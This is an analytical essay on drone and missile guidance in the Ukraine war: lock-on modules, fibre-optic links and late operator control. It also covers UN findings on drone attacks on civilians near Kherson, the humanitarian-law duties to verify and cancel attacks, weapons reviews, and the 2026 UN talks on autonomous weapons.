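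The main reply to the sceptic is that unaided pilots don't set a very high standard, since they get tired and frightened, and some are not very good. CSIS argues that automatic recognition eases the burden on pilots and counters decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye. Ukraine's defence ministry makes a similar claim about decoys for the country's mid-range drones, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (2026). If a box on the screen makes a pilot notice a gun under a net, the pilot has more targets to choose from, which improves the choice.

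Evidence from the field is mixed. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could see, even though developers had trained the software on a lot of footage of Russian tanks. Hipp expects the next version of Lancelot's software to equal the very best pilots, though he has a product to promote. Both could be right about their own systems. The officer was also comparing the software with good pilots, while the reply concerns tired ones, who might benefit from the software even if a rested expert would outperform it. However, a pilot who searches only inside the boxes will also miss any target the software missed.

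The reply may be strongest for civilians. A pilot concentrating on a truck may not notice two people walking behind it. Software that can tell a person from a vehicle could warn the pilot to look again, even if it can't tell a soldier from a civilian. A false alarm would distract the pilot for a few seconds, so designers could make such a warning much more sensitive than a box that proposes an attack. But a detector protects bystanders only if its display marks them as a reason to wait. The published accounts of the Azov and Bumblebee displays describe boxes around possible targets but don't mention a warning about people nearby.

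## Weapons that keep the operator in control until impact

A pilot who sees two people walk out from behind a truck can call off the attack only if the drone still receives commands. Lock-on modules compensate for a failing link by letting the tracker finish the attack. Other weapons rely on a link that lasts until impact, so the operator either keeps control throughout or can take it back after handing it to the tracker.

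### Flying on a cable

A fibre-optic FPV drone carries a spool of thin glass fibre, which unwinds behind it and connects it to the pilot's controls. Video and commands travel through the fibre as light, so radio jamming doesn't affect them. The fibre also keeps working behind a hill or close to the ground, and it gives off no signal that an enemy could trace to the crew.

Speaking at CSIS in May 2025, Kateryna Bondar said that a cable also gives a far better connection than radio. A clearer picture can help the pilot judge a target as well as steer, because it gives them a better chance of seeing who is standing next to a truck.

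The main drawbacks of a fibre-optic cable are its weight and the limits it puts on the drone's movement. Ukrainian manufacturers claim ranges of 40 to 50 kilometres, according to Bondar, compared with 5 to 15 for an ordinary FPV drone. But the spool's weight leaves less capacity for explosives, so drones with the longest ranges probably carry a small charge. The fibre can also catch on branches or wires and snap. Pilots therefore have a reason to fly simple routes and avoid circling back over their own cable, which makes it harder to take a second look at a doubtful target.

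Russia was the first to field these drones in large numbers, in 2024, and Ukraine soon followed. CEPA reports that they "continue to dominate the battlefield" while commanders wait for AI-enabled systems to improve. The 70 percent share, up from 20, is for Ukraine's National Guard alone, and neither army appears to publish an overall figure.

### Correcting a lock in flight

A weapon can have both a tracker and a link to the operator that lasts through the flight. The Israeli Spike missile, made by Rafael, has an imaging seeker, and a gunner can use it as a fire-and-forget weapon like the Javelin. Some versions also send the seeker's picture back to the gunner during the flight. The Spike LR uses an optical fibre, with a range of about four kilometres, and the much larger Spike NLOS uses radio, with a range of 25 kilometres or more.

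The gunner can launch a Spike from behind cover, choose a target from the missile's video, and then move the aim point or switch to another target. The tracker keeps the missile on whatever the gunner last marked. The handoff is therefore reversible, unlike on a Javelin. If a Spike LR averages 150 metres a second, a four-kilometre flight lasts about 27 seconds, which gives the gunner time to make one deliberate change, perhaps two.

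Some drone modules offer a cheaper version of this. Mezha's *Ukrainian Dwarf Engineering presented a universal auto-guidance module for FPV drones* describes one that lets the pilot move a sight around the screen while the drone flies in cruise mode. Vladyslav Piotrovsky, co-founder of Dwarf Engineering, says that most autopilots fix the sight at the centre of the picture, so the pilot has to turn the drone to aim. With Dwarf's module, the pilot can still adjust the mark or cancel the attack while the drone is homing in on the target, even at the last moment.

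Homing starts 400 to 800 metres from the target, which is 18 to 36 seconds before impact at 80 kilometres an hour. The company has also built a laser-guided drone with partners, which can aim from three kilometres. At the same speed, it would take more than two minutes to reach the target, long enough for a convoy to leave or a bus to arrive. The ability to cancel therefore matters much more on a drone like this than on one that locks on from 150 metres.

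Dwarf's module gives the pilot a weapon that works much like a Spike until jamming cuts the link, and much like a Javelin after that. The pilot can't know in advance when the change will happen.

### Why Britain added a laser to Brimstone

Unlike most of the weapons in this history, Britain's Brimstone moved work from the machine back to the operator. It is a 50-kilogram missile, developed from the Hellfire, that aircraft fire at vehicles. FlightGlobal reports that it was designed to attack massed formations of enemy armour. Originally, the crew had nothing to do after firing it, because a radar in its nose found a vehicle to hit.

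Crews firing the original Brimstone therefore selected a kind of object in an area. This was fairly safe in the war its designers had in mind, because almost every vehicle in the middle of a Soviet tank formation would have been military.

The missile reached the Royal Air Force in March 2005, about four years late according to CSIS, when Britain was fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan. According to Defense Media Network, a school bus full of children looks much the same on the missile's radar as a pickup truck full of insurgents. The rules of engagement also required a person to watch each attack until impact, so Britain could not use the missile even though it worked as designed.

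The air force responded with an urgent request for a second seeker that would home in on a laser spot. CSIS dates the request to 2007 and Army Technology to May 2008. The stated purpose was to reduce the risk of collateral damage by putting a person in the loop. FlightGlobal also cites targeting error as a reason. The RAF Museum's *MBDA Brimstone* dates the missile's first operational use to 2009. British aircraft have since used it over Afghanistan, Libya, Syria and Iraq.

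These reasons combine two problems, and the laser dealt with both. The radar couldn't tell a bus from a pickup, and a bus might drive up after launch. Someone could have solved the first problem by marking the pickup before launch, as a Javelin gunner does, but only someone still in control during the flight could respond to the second. Brimstone is therefore good evidence that British commanders wouldn't let a radar choose among vehicles where civilians were driving, but weaker evidence of how much the last few seconds of control are worth.

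Britain kept the older fire-and-forget mode. MBDA's *Brimstone datasheet* (2023) lists laser guidance for static targets that show up poorly on radar, combined laser and radar guidance for fast vehicles in cluttered surroundings, and fire-and-forget for attacking several targets at once. MBDA's earlier brochure, *Brimstone* (2017), presents operator control as a way "to meet restrictive rules of engagement". If those rules loosened in a war against a large army, operators could again let the same missile find its own targets.

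### Compared with lock-on

| | FPV drone with lock-on module | Fibre-optic FPV drone | Spike with video link | Brimstone, laser only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last moment of correction | When the link fails, possibly right after lock | A second or two before impact | A second or two before impact | A second or two before impact, within the seeker's view |
| Exposure of the operator | Crew kilometres away, but its radio can give it away | Crew kilometres away, with no radio control signal to trace | Gunner can stay behind cover | Someone must keep the target in view and hold the laser on it |
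| Operators per weapon | One pilot for nearly the whole flight | One pilot for the whole flight | One gunner for the whole flight, unless fired and forgotten | One laser for each target under attack |
| If the link fails | The drone attacks whatever it is tracking | The pilot loses the drone, which usually crashes | The tracker can continue with its last lock | The missile loses its mark and will probably miss |

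Infantry want fire-and-forget missiles mainly to reduce their exposure. That matters little for drone pilots, who sit in a dugout several kilometres back whether or not they steer until impact. Much of the danger comes earlier, when crews travel to their positions, and handing over an attack 20 seconds before impact does not reduce it. Yevhen, a pilot in the Khartia Brigade, told CEPA that crews walk the last five to seven kilometres because enemy drones watch the roads.

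Lock-on alone doesn't save much labour either. At 80 kilometres an hour, a drone takes 15 minutes to reach a target 20 kilometres away. A module that takes over at 500 metres flies only the last 23 seconds, about 2.5 percent of the trip. One person can supervise several drones only if software also does most of the flying and searching, as on the Hornet. Lock-on does save labour with missiles. One crew can attack several vehicles at once with fire-and-forget Brimstones, while a laser can mark only one vehicle at a time.

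The weapons differ most when the link fails, because a broken cable normally ends the attack, while losing the radio link after lock-on does not. An army that mainly wants to destroy trucks will prefer the module. One fighting in a town full of civilians has reason to prefer the cable, although an armed drone that falls in a street is also dangerous. Designers could combine a cable with a tracker, but would then have to decide what the drone should do after the cable breaks.

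### How much the last seconds add

A pilot who stays in control longer will probably judge better, because the target gets bigger in the picture and any change becomes visible. The improvement depends on the quality of the link, and a rough calculation can estimate its size.

Suppose a pilot flies a drone at a truck at 80 kilometres an hour, or about 22 metres a second, and keeps control instead of handing over to automatic guidance at 500 metres. The pilot needs two seconds to notice a problem and react. A good cable adds no noticeable delay, but a poor radio link adds two and a half seconds, the middle of the range that Ukrainian operators have reported.

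| Link | Last picture that can still change the result | Useful viewing time gained after 500 m | Size of the truck compared with 500 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cable | From 44 m | About 20 seconds | 11 times |
| Poor radio that lasts until impact | From 100 m | 18 seconds | 5 times |
| Poor radio that fails at 300 m | From 400 m | 4.5 seconds | 1.25 times |

These figures ignore the distance a drone needs to turn away, so real pilots would have a little less time. Even so, a pilot who controls the drone by cable gets a far better look at the truck than one who hands over at 500 metres. He may see a red cross, a child in the cab or a driver with raised hands. Late control is worth very little to a pilot whose radio fails at 300 metres, because he gains less than five seconds and a picture in which the truck is only slightly bigger, probably with interference across it.

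Even up close, the crew may see people beside an ordinary truck but be unable to tell whether it is carrying shells or food. If they know what the cargo is, they usually found out before the dive.

A pilot steering a twitchy drone by hand at a moving vehicle has to concentrate on keeping it on course, and may look mostly at the point he wants to hit. With a Spike, or with a Dwarf module and a working link, the tracker steers and the operator is free to watch the surroundings. This may well allow better judgment than either full manual control or a lock the operator cannot cancel. But an operator with nothing to do might equally stop paying attention, and no published trial seems to have compared the three arrangements.

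### The attacks on civilians around Kherson

The attacks in and around the southern city of Kherson are a harder test of late control, because pilots there often had a clear picture and enough time. The Dnipro river is the front line, with Russian forces on the left bank and the city on the right. In *Deadly Drones* (2025), the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine counts civilian casualties from short-range drones, most of which send their operators live video. The Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, a separate body set up by the UN Human Rights Council, has investigated the attacks along the river as possible crimes.

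| Period | Area | Killed | Injured | Who counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2022 to April 2025 | All of Ukraine | 395 | 2,635 | UN monitoring mission |
| February 2022 to April 2025 | Kherson region, Ukrainian-held part | 179 | 1,481 | UN monitoring mission |
| June 2024 to 10 March 2025 | Two districts of Kherson region | 146 | 1,405 | Ukrainian prosecutors |
| July 2024 to October 2025 | Kherson, Dnipropetrovsk and Mykolaiv regions | Over 200 | Over 2,000 | Local authorities |

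The rows overlap, so they can't be added. The mission's figures are the most reliable, because it verifies each casualty. By its count, more than half of the civilians that short-range drones killed or injured up to April 2025 were in Ukrainian-held parts of Kherson region.

The mission recorded at least 237 attacks on civilian cars and buses that killed or injured people, and at least 29 on ambulances and first responders. Its staff also reviewed more than 100 videos posted by pro-Russian channels. The videos show operators scanning a wide area, picking out a moving car that is clearly visible on the screen, following it and attacking. Sometimes the operators seem to have attacked the first moving vehicle they saw. In Kherson, drones followed buses along their regular routes and dropped munitions through the roof ventilation hatches.

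One of the mission's witnesses, a 68-year-old man, was driving home with his wife from buying vegetables in October 2024 when he noticed a drone following the car. He stopped and got out, pulled at his grey hair to show that he was old, and then raised his hands to show that he was unarmed. At that moment the operator dropped a shell on him. He survived with injuries.

Mistaken identity could explain some of the attacks. The mission found that soldiers on both sides have worn civilian clothes or used civilian cars, which violates the laws of war and makes it harder to tell who is in a car. But mistaken identity can't explain the attacks on marked ambulances or on a man with his hands up. *They are hunting us* (Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, 2025), which draws on over 300 videos and interviews with 91 people, found that most attacks took place in daylight and that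 the operators could see their targets well. Some operators waited for a car to stop and its passengers to open the doors before dropping the explosive.

The Commission of Inquiry concluded that the attacks were deliberate and amounted to war crimes and to murder as a crime against humanity. In October 2025 it extended this finding to more than 300 kilometres of the river and also found forcible transfer of civilians, thousands of whom had fled.

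Many of these drones dropped munitions and flew home. Their operators had control until release, a few seconds before impact. According to the Commission, such drones were the main type at first, and drones that explode on impact became more common during 2025. The difference barely affects the argument, since operators of both types watched people through a camera and could have turned away.

The mission also counted 61 civilians killed and 282 injured in Russian-held territory by April 2025, about 11 percent of the total, including people on buses and in ambulances. It had no Ukrainian drone footage to review because none was public. The Commission looked into Russian allegations against Ukrainian operators but couldn't reach a conclusion because Russia gave it no access and didn't answer its questions.

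In July 2026, short-range drones killed 111 civilians and injured 710 across the country, a monthly record according to Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026).

### Being able to stop and wanting to

To prevent a wrong attack, the operator must notice the problem, still have a link to the weapon, and be willing to stop the attack. The chance of doing so is the product of the three probabilities.

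Suppose, as before, that pilots notice 80 percent of problems and a radio link lasts long enough half of the time. A careful pilot who is willing to stop in 95 percent of such cases will prevent 38 percent of wrong attacks by radio and 76 percent with a cable that never breaks. A pilot who is willing to stop in only 5 percent will prevent 2 percent by radio and 4 percent with the cable. The numbers are invented, but a more reliable link helps most when the pilot is already willing to stop. Even by radio, the careful pilot prevents far more wrong attacks than the other pilot does with the cable.

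An operator's willingness depends partly on orders. Russian Telegram channels declared parts of Kherson a "red zone" in which any vehicle was a legitimate target. The monitoring mission couldn't verify whether the posts reflected official policy, but found the attacks consistent with a policy of targeting any vehicle or person in a given area. The Commission concluded that such a policy existed. A pilot who follows it selects each car manually, but the criterion for what to attack is as crude as in the reported test of ten quadcopters near Bakhmut.

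About two-thirds of the civilians that drones killed or injured were men, while the share for other weapons in Kherson region is generally 50 to 55 percent. The mission suggests that operators may have assumed, without checking, that men were soldiers. Part of the gap could also arise because artillery hits people at home, while drones mostly hit people outdoors or in vehicles, who may more often be men.

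The monitoring mission's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) records no civilian casualties from attacks in Kherson region, only from mines, during a local cease-fire in October 2026 around Oleshky, across the river from Kherson. Casualties in the region rose again after the cease-fire ended, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian attacks kill 9, injure 19 across Ukraine over past day* (2026). The pilots presumably had the same drones and cameras throughout, but during the cease-fire they were not supposed to attack. This is evidence that commanders can stop the attacks. It doesn't show how well pilots tell civilians from soldiers during fighting, because a cease-fire also stops attacks on soldiers.

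Late control still has some use. Some pilots have surely called off attacks because they saw a child or a red cross at the last moment, which they could do only because they still had a link. There is no count of these cases for either side. The UN's figures cover attacks that went ahead, and Russian channels had little reason to post videos of pilots turning away.

A video link that lasts until impact also leaves a record of what the operator saw. The Commission could establish what the Kherson operators saw because footage from the drones' cameras had been transmitted, saved and, in this case, boastfully published. According to Mezha, Dwarf Engineering's module erases all its data when it loses power. That keeps the software out of enemy hands, but after a strike on the wrong car, investigators would have only the video that reached the pilot before the link failed.

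## Legal duties when a target is designated

Most of the law on choosing targets is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It was almost two decades old when the Javelin entered service, and it sets rules for people but has none on trackers or locks. With a lock-on weapon, people have to meet most of those rules before the handoff, because it may be impossible to change the attack afterwards.

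### The rules behind the click

Under the rule of distinction, forces may attack only enemy fighters and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes "an effective contribution to military action" and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A truck carrying shells to a gun qualifies, but it no longer does if the army sells it to a farmer. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

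Article 50 requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52 has a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Kamaz trucks are hard to classify under this rule because both soldiers and civilians drive them, and neither use is clearly the normal one. The presumption about persons still covers the driver.

Article 41 protects prisoners, people who clearly express an intention to surrender, and people too badly wounded or ill to defend themselves, as long as they do nothing hostile and don't try to escape. It applies if the attacker recognised their condition or should have recognised it. The Wall Street Journal reported that a Russian soldier surrendered to a Ukrainian drone near Bakhmut in May 2023. When he gestured that he wanted to give up, the crew stopped attacking, dropped a note telling him to follow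 the drone, and led him to Ukrainian lines. A drone that had locked on and lost its link to the crew would have continued the attack.

If a tank crew climbs out with their hands up to surrender, nobody may aim at the crew, but the tank is still a military objective. The Protocol's proportionality rule covers only harm to civilians and civilian objects, and lawyers disagree about whether an attacker must also weigh harm to surrendering soldiers beside a lawful target.

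Article 57 requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to limit civilian harm. They must not launch the attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Once an attack is under way, the attacker must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

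The law professor Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that an attacker has to verify a target before assessing proportionality, because the proportionality rule covers only attacks on military objectives. With a lock-on drone, the estimate of harm also has to cover the time from lock to impact. In 23 seconds, a bus travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 300 metres. If impact is 23 seconds away, a pilot who sees a bus 300 metres from the targeted truck and driving towards it should expect the bus to be there when the drone arrives.

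Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the Protocol. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Israel and Turkey never joined. These three states must still follow the Protocol's rules that are also customary law, which general state practice has made binding on them. A 2005 study of customary law by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, found that most of these rules are binding in civil wars as well as in wars between states.

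| Rule | In the Protocol | Customary? | Position of the United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distinction | Articles 48, 51 and 52 | Yes | Accepts it |
| Civilian status in case of doubt | Articles 50 and 52 | Less settled | Its military manual rejected a legal presumption until July 2023, then adopted a similar one |
| Protection of the surrendering and wounded | Article 41 | Yes | Accepts it |
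| Verification and other precautions | Article 57(2)(a) | Yes | Accepts a duty to take feasible precautions |
| Proportionality | Articles 51 and 57 | Yes | Accepts it |
| Cancelling or suspending an attack | Article 57(2)(b) | Yes | Accepts it as a feasible precaution |
| Review of new weapons | Article 36 | Disputed | Reviews weapons under its own regulations |

### Whether a pilot "decides upon" an attack

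When Switzerland ratified the Protocol, it declared that the precautions in Article 57(2) bound only commanders at battalion level or above. On that reading, hardly any FPV pilot would have a duty to verify a target. Switzerland withdrew the declaration in 2005.

Britain's military manual places the duty to verify a target on anyone with discretion over how an attack proceeds, from a commander-in-chief down to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative. This is the better reading for drones, because the pilot usually has the most recent view of the target and the duty would achieve little if it fell only on people who couldn't see it.

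A pilot who patrols a road and picks a vehicle decides upon the attack in this sense. So does an operator who approves a box that software has drawn, even if the approval is quick. A pilot who is ordered to hit a particular vehicle is a harder case, as in the Kharkiv strike that Heorhii Volkov ordered. Volkov decided to attack, but somebody still had to mark the right vehicle. NATO doctrine calls this last check positive identification. According to Sari, a target may go through months of intelligence work, legal review and approval, but the crew must still determine that the object in front of them is the one on the list.

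FPV crews rarely work from such a list. Most of their attacks are what NATO calls dynamic targeting, in which the crew has to deal quickly with a target that turns up. Fewer people then have less time to make the same checks, so more of the legal duty probably rests on the pilot.

Even a pilot with no discretion may not knowingly attack a civilian, whatever his orders. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on Additional Protocol I also interprets the duty to cancel an attack as applying primarily to the people carrying it out, because they are the ones likely to see that something is wrong.

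### What is feasible through a failing feed

Many states define "feasible" as practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. No rule sets a minimum picture quality or number of seconds.

Austria declared on ratification that a commander's decision should be judged by the information he actually had at the time. That helps a pilot whose video is breaking up. But a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 air war for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal concluded that commanders must also set up an effective system for gathering information about targets and direct their forces to use the available technical means to identify them. The two views are compatible, because Austria's concerns the moment of decision and the committee's also covers the preparation. A pilot may have done all he could with a grainy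 picture while his commander failed to send an available reconnaissance drone.

Sari divides verification into four parts: gathering information, judging its reliability, determining the target's legal status, and establishing which object is the target. A unit can do much of the first three before the attack drone takes off, so the last seconds of video are mostly needed to establish which object is the target. A poor video feed is therefore less of a legal problem when another drone has watched a howitzer all morning than when the pilot has just found a figure walking along a tree line.

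If doubt remains, the presumption of civilian status should stop the attack. States disagree about how much doubt is needed. Britain applies the presumption only where substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the information reasonably available, and says the presumption doesn't override a commander's duty to protect troops. The Yugoslavia tribunal asked in its 2003 *Galić* judgment whether an attacker could reasonably believe that the person was a combatant. Neither test sets a percentage. But a pilot who is 70 percent sure that his targets are soldiers, and whose confidence matches his accuracy, will be wrong in about three attacks out of ten, which seems to leave substantial doubt.

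The ICRC and Sari also disagree about when verification must be complete for weapons that search for a type of target. The ICRC suggests that the operator must finish verifying before activating the weapon. Sari replies that the duty applies to the actual object under attack, so nobody can finish verifying until someone or something has found that object. Sari writes that an operator who has already picked a specific target must verify it before launching the attack. On an FPV drone, the equivalent moment is the handoff, because the pilot often hasn't found the target at take-off.

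Sari's argument is logically stronger, because a general description of a tank can't show whether a particular tank has surrendered, but the ICRC's position has a practical merit. The ICRC also holds that people may never delegate legal assessments to a machine. If both points are right, an operator may release a searching weapon only where everything it could find and attack is very likely to be lawful, such as a formation of warships far from other traffic. Sari's reading allows wider use of such weapons, but someone would have to explain how a machine would complete the verification.

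### Whether the duty to cancel ends at lock

On 12 April 1999 a NATO aircraft sent a guided bomb at a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge in Serbia, and a passenger train came onto the bridge while the bomb was in flight. General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, said that the crew member guiding the bomb noticed movement on the screen less than a second before impact, when it had locked and he could no longer divert it. The crew then aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge and hit the train again, and at least ten people died in the two strikes.

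A critic later calculated that NATO had shown the cockpit video at several times its real speed. The prosecutor's committee found that even by his figures, the crew probably had less than seven or eight seconds to react. It advised against an investigation, though its members disagreed about whether the second bomb showed recklessness. The committee's reasoning depended on how much time the crew had to respond, not only on the lock.

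Britain's declaration on Article 57(2)(b) limits the duty to cancel an attack to people with "the authority and practical possibility" to do so. On this reading, a Javelin gunner can't breach the duty during the missile's flight, because the gunner can't cancel the attack after launch. State practice strongly supports this reading. Gunners can't recall an artillery shell either, and armies have used fire-and-forget missiles for three decades without treating them as unlawful.

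The opposing argument concerns the earlier choice of weapon. Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians and feasible precautions in choosing the means of attack. A commander who can keep the ability to cancel with little disadvantage may therefore have to keep it. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two lawyers then at the US Naval War College, defended autonomous weapons in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013), but accepted that an attacker must use a different weapon if one is available that would spare civilians without sacrificing military advantage. Since 2021, the ICRC has asked for rules that ensure human supervision of autonomous weapons and timely intervention. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text*, a December 2025 draft from the UN talks, similarly asks states to ensure that people can deactivate such weapons in time or that the weapons can neutralise themselves.

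Both arguments can be right about the same attack. Suppose a crew has a fibre-optic drone and a radio drone with a lock-on module, and the target is a truck beside a market. If the fibre-optic drone could do the job equally well, sending the radio drone gives up control late in the attack for no benefit. The breach is that choice, and the failure to cancel 20 seconds later is only its consequence. If the fibre-optic drone couldn't reach the truck or carried too small a charge, the commander has a military reason to use lock-on, which the definition of "feasible" allows for. On an open road near the front, with no civilians in sight, the choice hardly matters legally.

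On many modules, the pilot can still abort after pressing the button, for as long as the link lasts. A pilot who takes off the goggles as soon as the frame turns red may therefore be failing in a duty he still has. He could argue that nothing "became apparent" to him, but given the duty of constant care, that defence is weak if one look at the screen would have shown him the bus.

The Russian drones found around Zaporizhzhia had no antenna for contact with an operator, so whoever sent them could not cancel the attack after take-off. Using such a drone in a city is harder to justify than locking on to a military truck from 500 metres away.

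### Who answers for a track swap

Suppose a pilot verifies an army truck as the target and marks it correctly, but the link fails and the tracker switches to a bread van. The weapon then hits the van, which nobody had verified as a target, and kills the driver.

Often no one will be criminally liable in this case. Under the Protocol, attacking civilians is a grave breach only if done wilfully, and the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court punishes intentionally directing attacks at them. The pilot directed the attack at a truck. A commander who knew that the module often switched targets in traffic and still sent it down a busy road could be liable under the *Galić* judgment, which counted recklessness as wilful. But the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, which many lawyers read as excluding recklessness.

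| Before the swap | Who may have to answer |
| --- | --- |
| The pilot marked the truck without checking what was around it | The pilot, and perhaps the commander who allowed it |
| The commander knew of the fault and ordered the attack in mixed traffic | The commander |
| The army fielded the module without testing it among similar vehicles | The state, for an inadequate weapons review |
| Everyone tested, checked and chose with care | Probably no individual; the state's liability is disputed |

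The state's responsibility is harder to settle. Article 91 makes a party to the conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do, and liable for compensation if they violate the Protocol. Many military lawyers hold that a reasonable mistake isn't a violation, so the driver's family may have no claim if everyone took the precautions they could. Others argue that the state has still attacked a civilian and is responsible even if no one was at fault. The law professor Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which states would pay for serious violations even when no person had the intent a crime requires.

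Crootof's approach suits a track swap well, because the army chose the module and benefits from its hits. It would also give the army a financial reason to find out how often its trackers swap targets. But states have shown little interest in it, and a victim's family would still have to prove what happened after the video stopped.

Manufacturers are unlikely to be held liable instead, at least in American courts. Families of Marines killed by the Maverick missile at Khafji sued Hughes Aircraft, and a federal judge dismissed the case in 1993. The judge relied partly on an exception for combat activities, which Congress wrote to protect the government from such claims, and partly on the risk of exposing military secrets.

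The GGE on LAWS draft states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". The US military manual similarly places the duties on people, not the weapon. This rules out blaming the software, but it doesn't identify who is responsible when the pilot, commander and engineers each did their part reasonably well.

### Reviewing a module added in the field

Article 36 requires a state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Both Russia and Ukraine have this duty. But soldiers often fit lock-on modules themselves, and a module that costs $50 to $100 and contains no explosive doesn't look like a new weapon.

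Most of the national definitions Sari collects would cover a module that steers the charge onto its target. Australia and Denmark count the equipment a weapon needs to function as intended as part of the weapon system, and France describes a combination of equipment linked by "functional dependencies". The module meets both descriptions. An army could cite the US Navy's handbook, which excludes delivery platforms from its definition of a weapon, but a drone that explodes with its charge is closer to a missile than to an aircraft that drops a bomb, and the module controls where the drone goes.

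A legal review of a hand-flown drone doesn't cover the same drone with a lock-on module added, because the pilot did the tracking in the version the lawyers reviewed. Under the GGE on LAWS draft, states should review modifications that significantly affect how an autonomous weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. The same standard would be sensible for lock-on modules. It would cover a software update that changes how the tracker recovers a lost target, but not a new battery.

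The Protocol bans weapons that attackers can't direct at a specific military objective. The central test of a lock-on module is therefore whether it hits the object the pilot marked when a similar object is nearby. Testers should also check what the drone does when it loses both its link and its target, how the pilot's display affects decisions, and how performance changes in rain, at dusk or on the cheap camera that units actually use.

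A small trial can't show that a module's error rate is low. If a module hits the correct one of two trucks in all 30 flights, its true error rate could still be 10 percent, since a module with that rate would complete 30 flights without an error about 4 percent of the time. Ruling out an error rate of 1 percent with similar confidence takes about 300 flights without an error. Inert drones can repeat these flights cheaply, so cost is not a good reason to skip them.

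Few modules would fail the review outright. A more useful result would be a list of conditions for their use, such as not locking onto a vehicle in a column that includes civilian traffic. Those conditions help only if the pilot, who may have learned to use the module in an afternoon, is told about them.

States don't have to publish their legal reviews of weapons, and neither Russia nor Ukraine appears to have published one for a lock-on module. Ukraine's codification procedure, which makes a drone easier to buy, may involve some of the same tests, but approval for purchase isn't a finding that a weapon is lawful. In March 2026, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the UN talks that Article 36 already makes reviews a legal obligation. It wanted the draft's other measures, which were presented in the text as additions to states' legal duties, to become binding too.

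### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) held 30 days of formal meetings on lethal autonomous weapons over three years. On 4 September 2026 it adopted a report with elements for a possible instrument.

Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and attack a target with deadly results without an operator taking part. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), also by Sari, argues that the emphasis on capability makes the description very broad. The description could cover sensors and computers that merely might contribute to an attack, and so might subject them to weapons review. Sari doubts that this was clearly intended.

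According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. By contrast, a weapon that picks objects from a class of targets remains within the description. A drone that only follows the truck its pilot marked therefore seems to fall outside it.

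This resembles the line in Directive 3000.09, except that the Directive's semi-autonomous category depends on what users intend. The chair said that only what a system can do counts, not its purpose or primary function. A Bumblebee that can find and attack vehicles on its own could therefore fall within paragraph 25 even on a flight where the pilot marks the target. A very literal reading could also cover any tracker that can switch to a truck nobody chose, but that would include the Javelin, which the diplomats presumably didn't intend.

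#### What the governments and the ICRC want

The ICRC argues for new binding rules. In an August working paper (ICRC, 2026), it called the description in paragraph 25 essential and opposed narrowing it. In December, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the ICRC's law blog, argued for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes lock-on weapons with a human-selected target, so the ICRC relies on the existing duties for those.

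Russia considers existing law sufficient. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a September preparatory meeting, records the Russian delegate saying that human control is important but that states should decide its forms and methods themselves. The delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions and expected autonomous weapons to bring humanitarian benefits.

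The United States also resisted detailed requirements. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that the United States and Russia forced the removal of a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site relaying the same report, adds that the two countries had provisions on predictability, reliability and ethical considerations removed during about 15 hours of closed talks. It also notes that the Pentagon had not published an update of Directive 3000.09 by late September. Removing the review requirement affects drones that propose or choose targets much more than drones with a basic module, whose pilot finds the truck himself.

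Ukraine says that a human must make the decision to strike. A pilot who marks a particular truck meets that requirement. Ukraine has published much less about how its forces should apply the rules on verifying targets and cancelling attacks once the link is lost. The delegate from Turkey, which makes the Kargu-2, told the group that references to human control shouldn't require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use, and that the text creates no new obligations for states outside the Protocol.

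Austria complained in September that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch also found the report incomplete, but judged it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

#### The November conference

The treaty's review conference met in Geneva in November 2026 and had to decide whether to start those negotiations. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the mandate shrank. Løvold favours a treaty, but gives a detailed account of the wording.

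A clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday night, the draft instead proposed "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, it still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both the word "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 a.m., the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included the prohibitions and restrictions.

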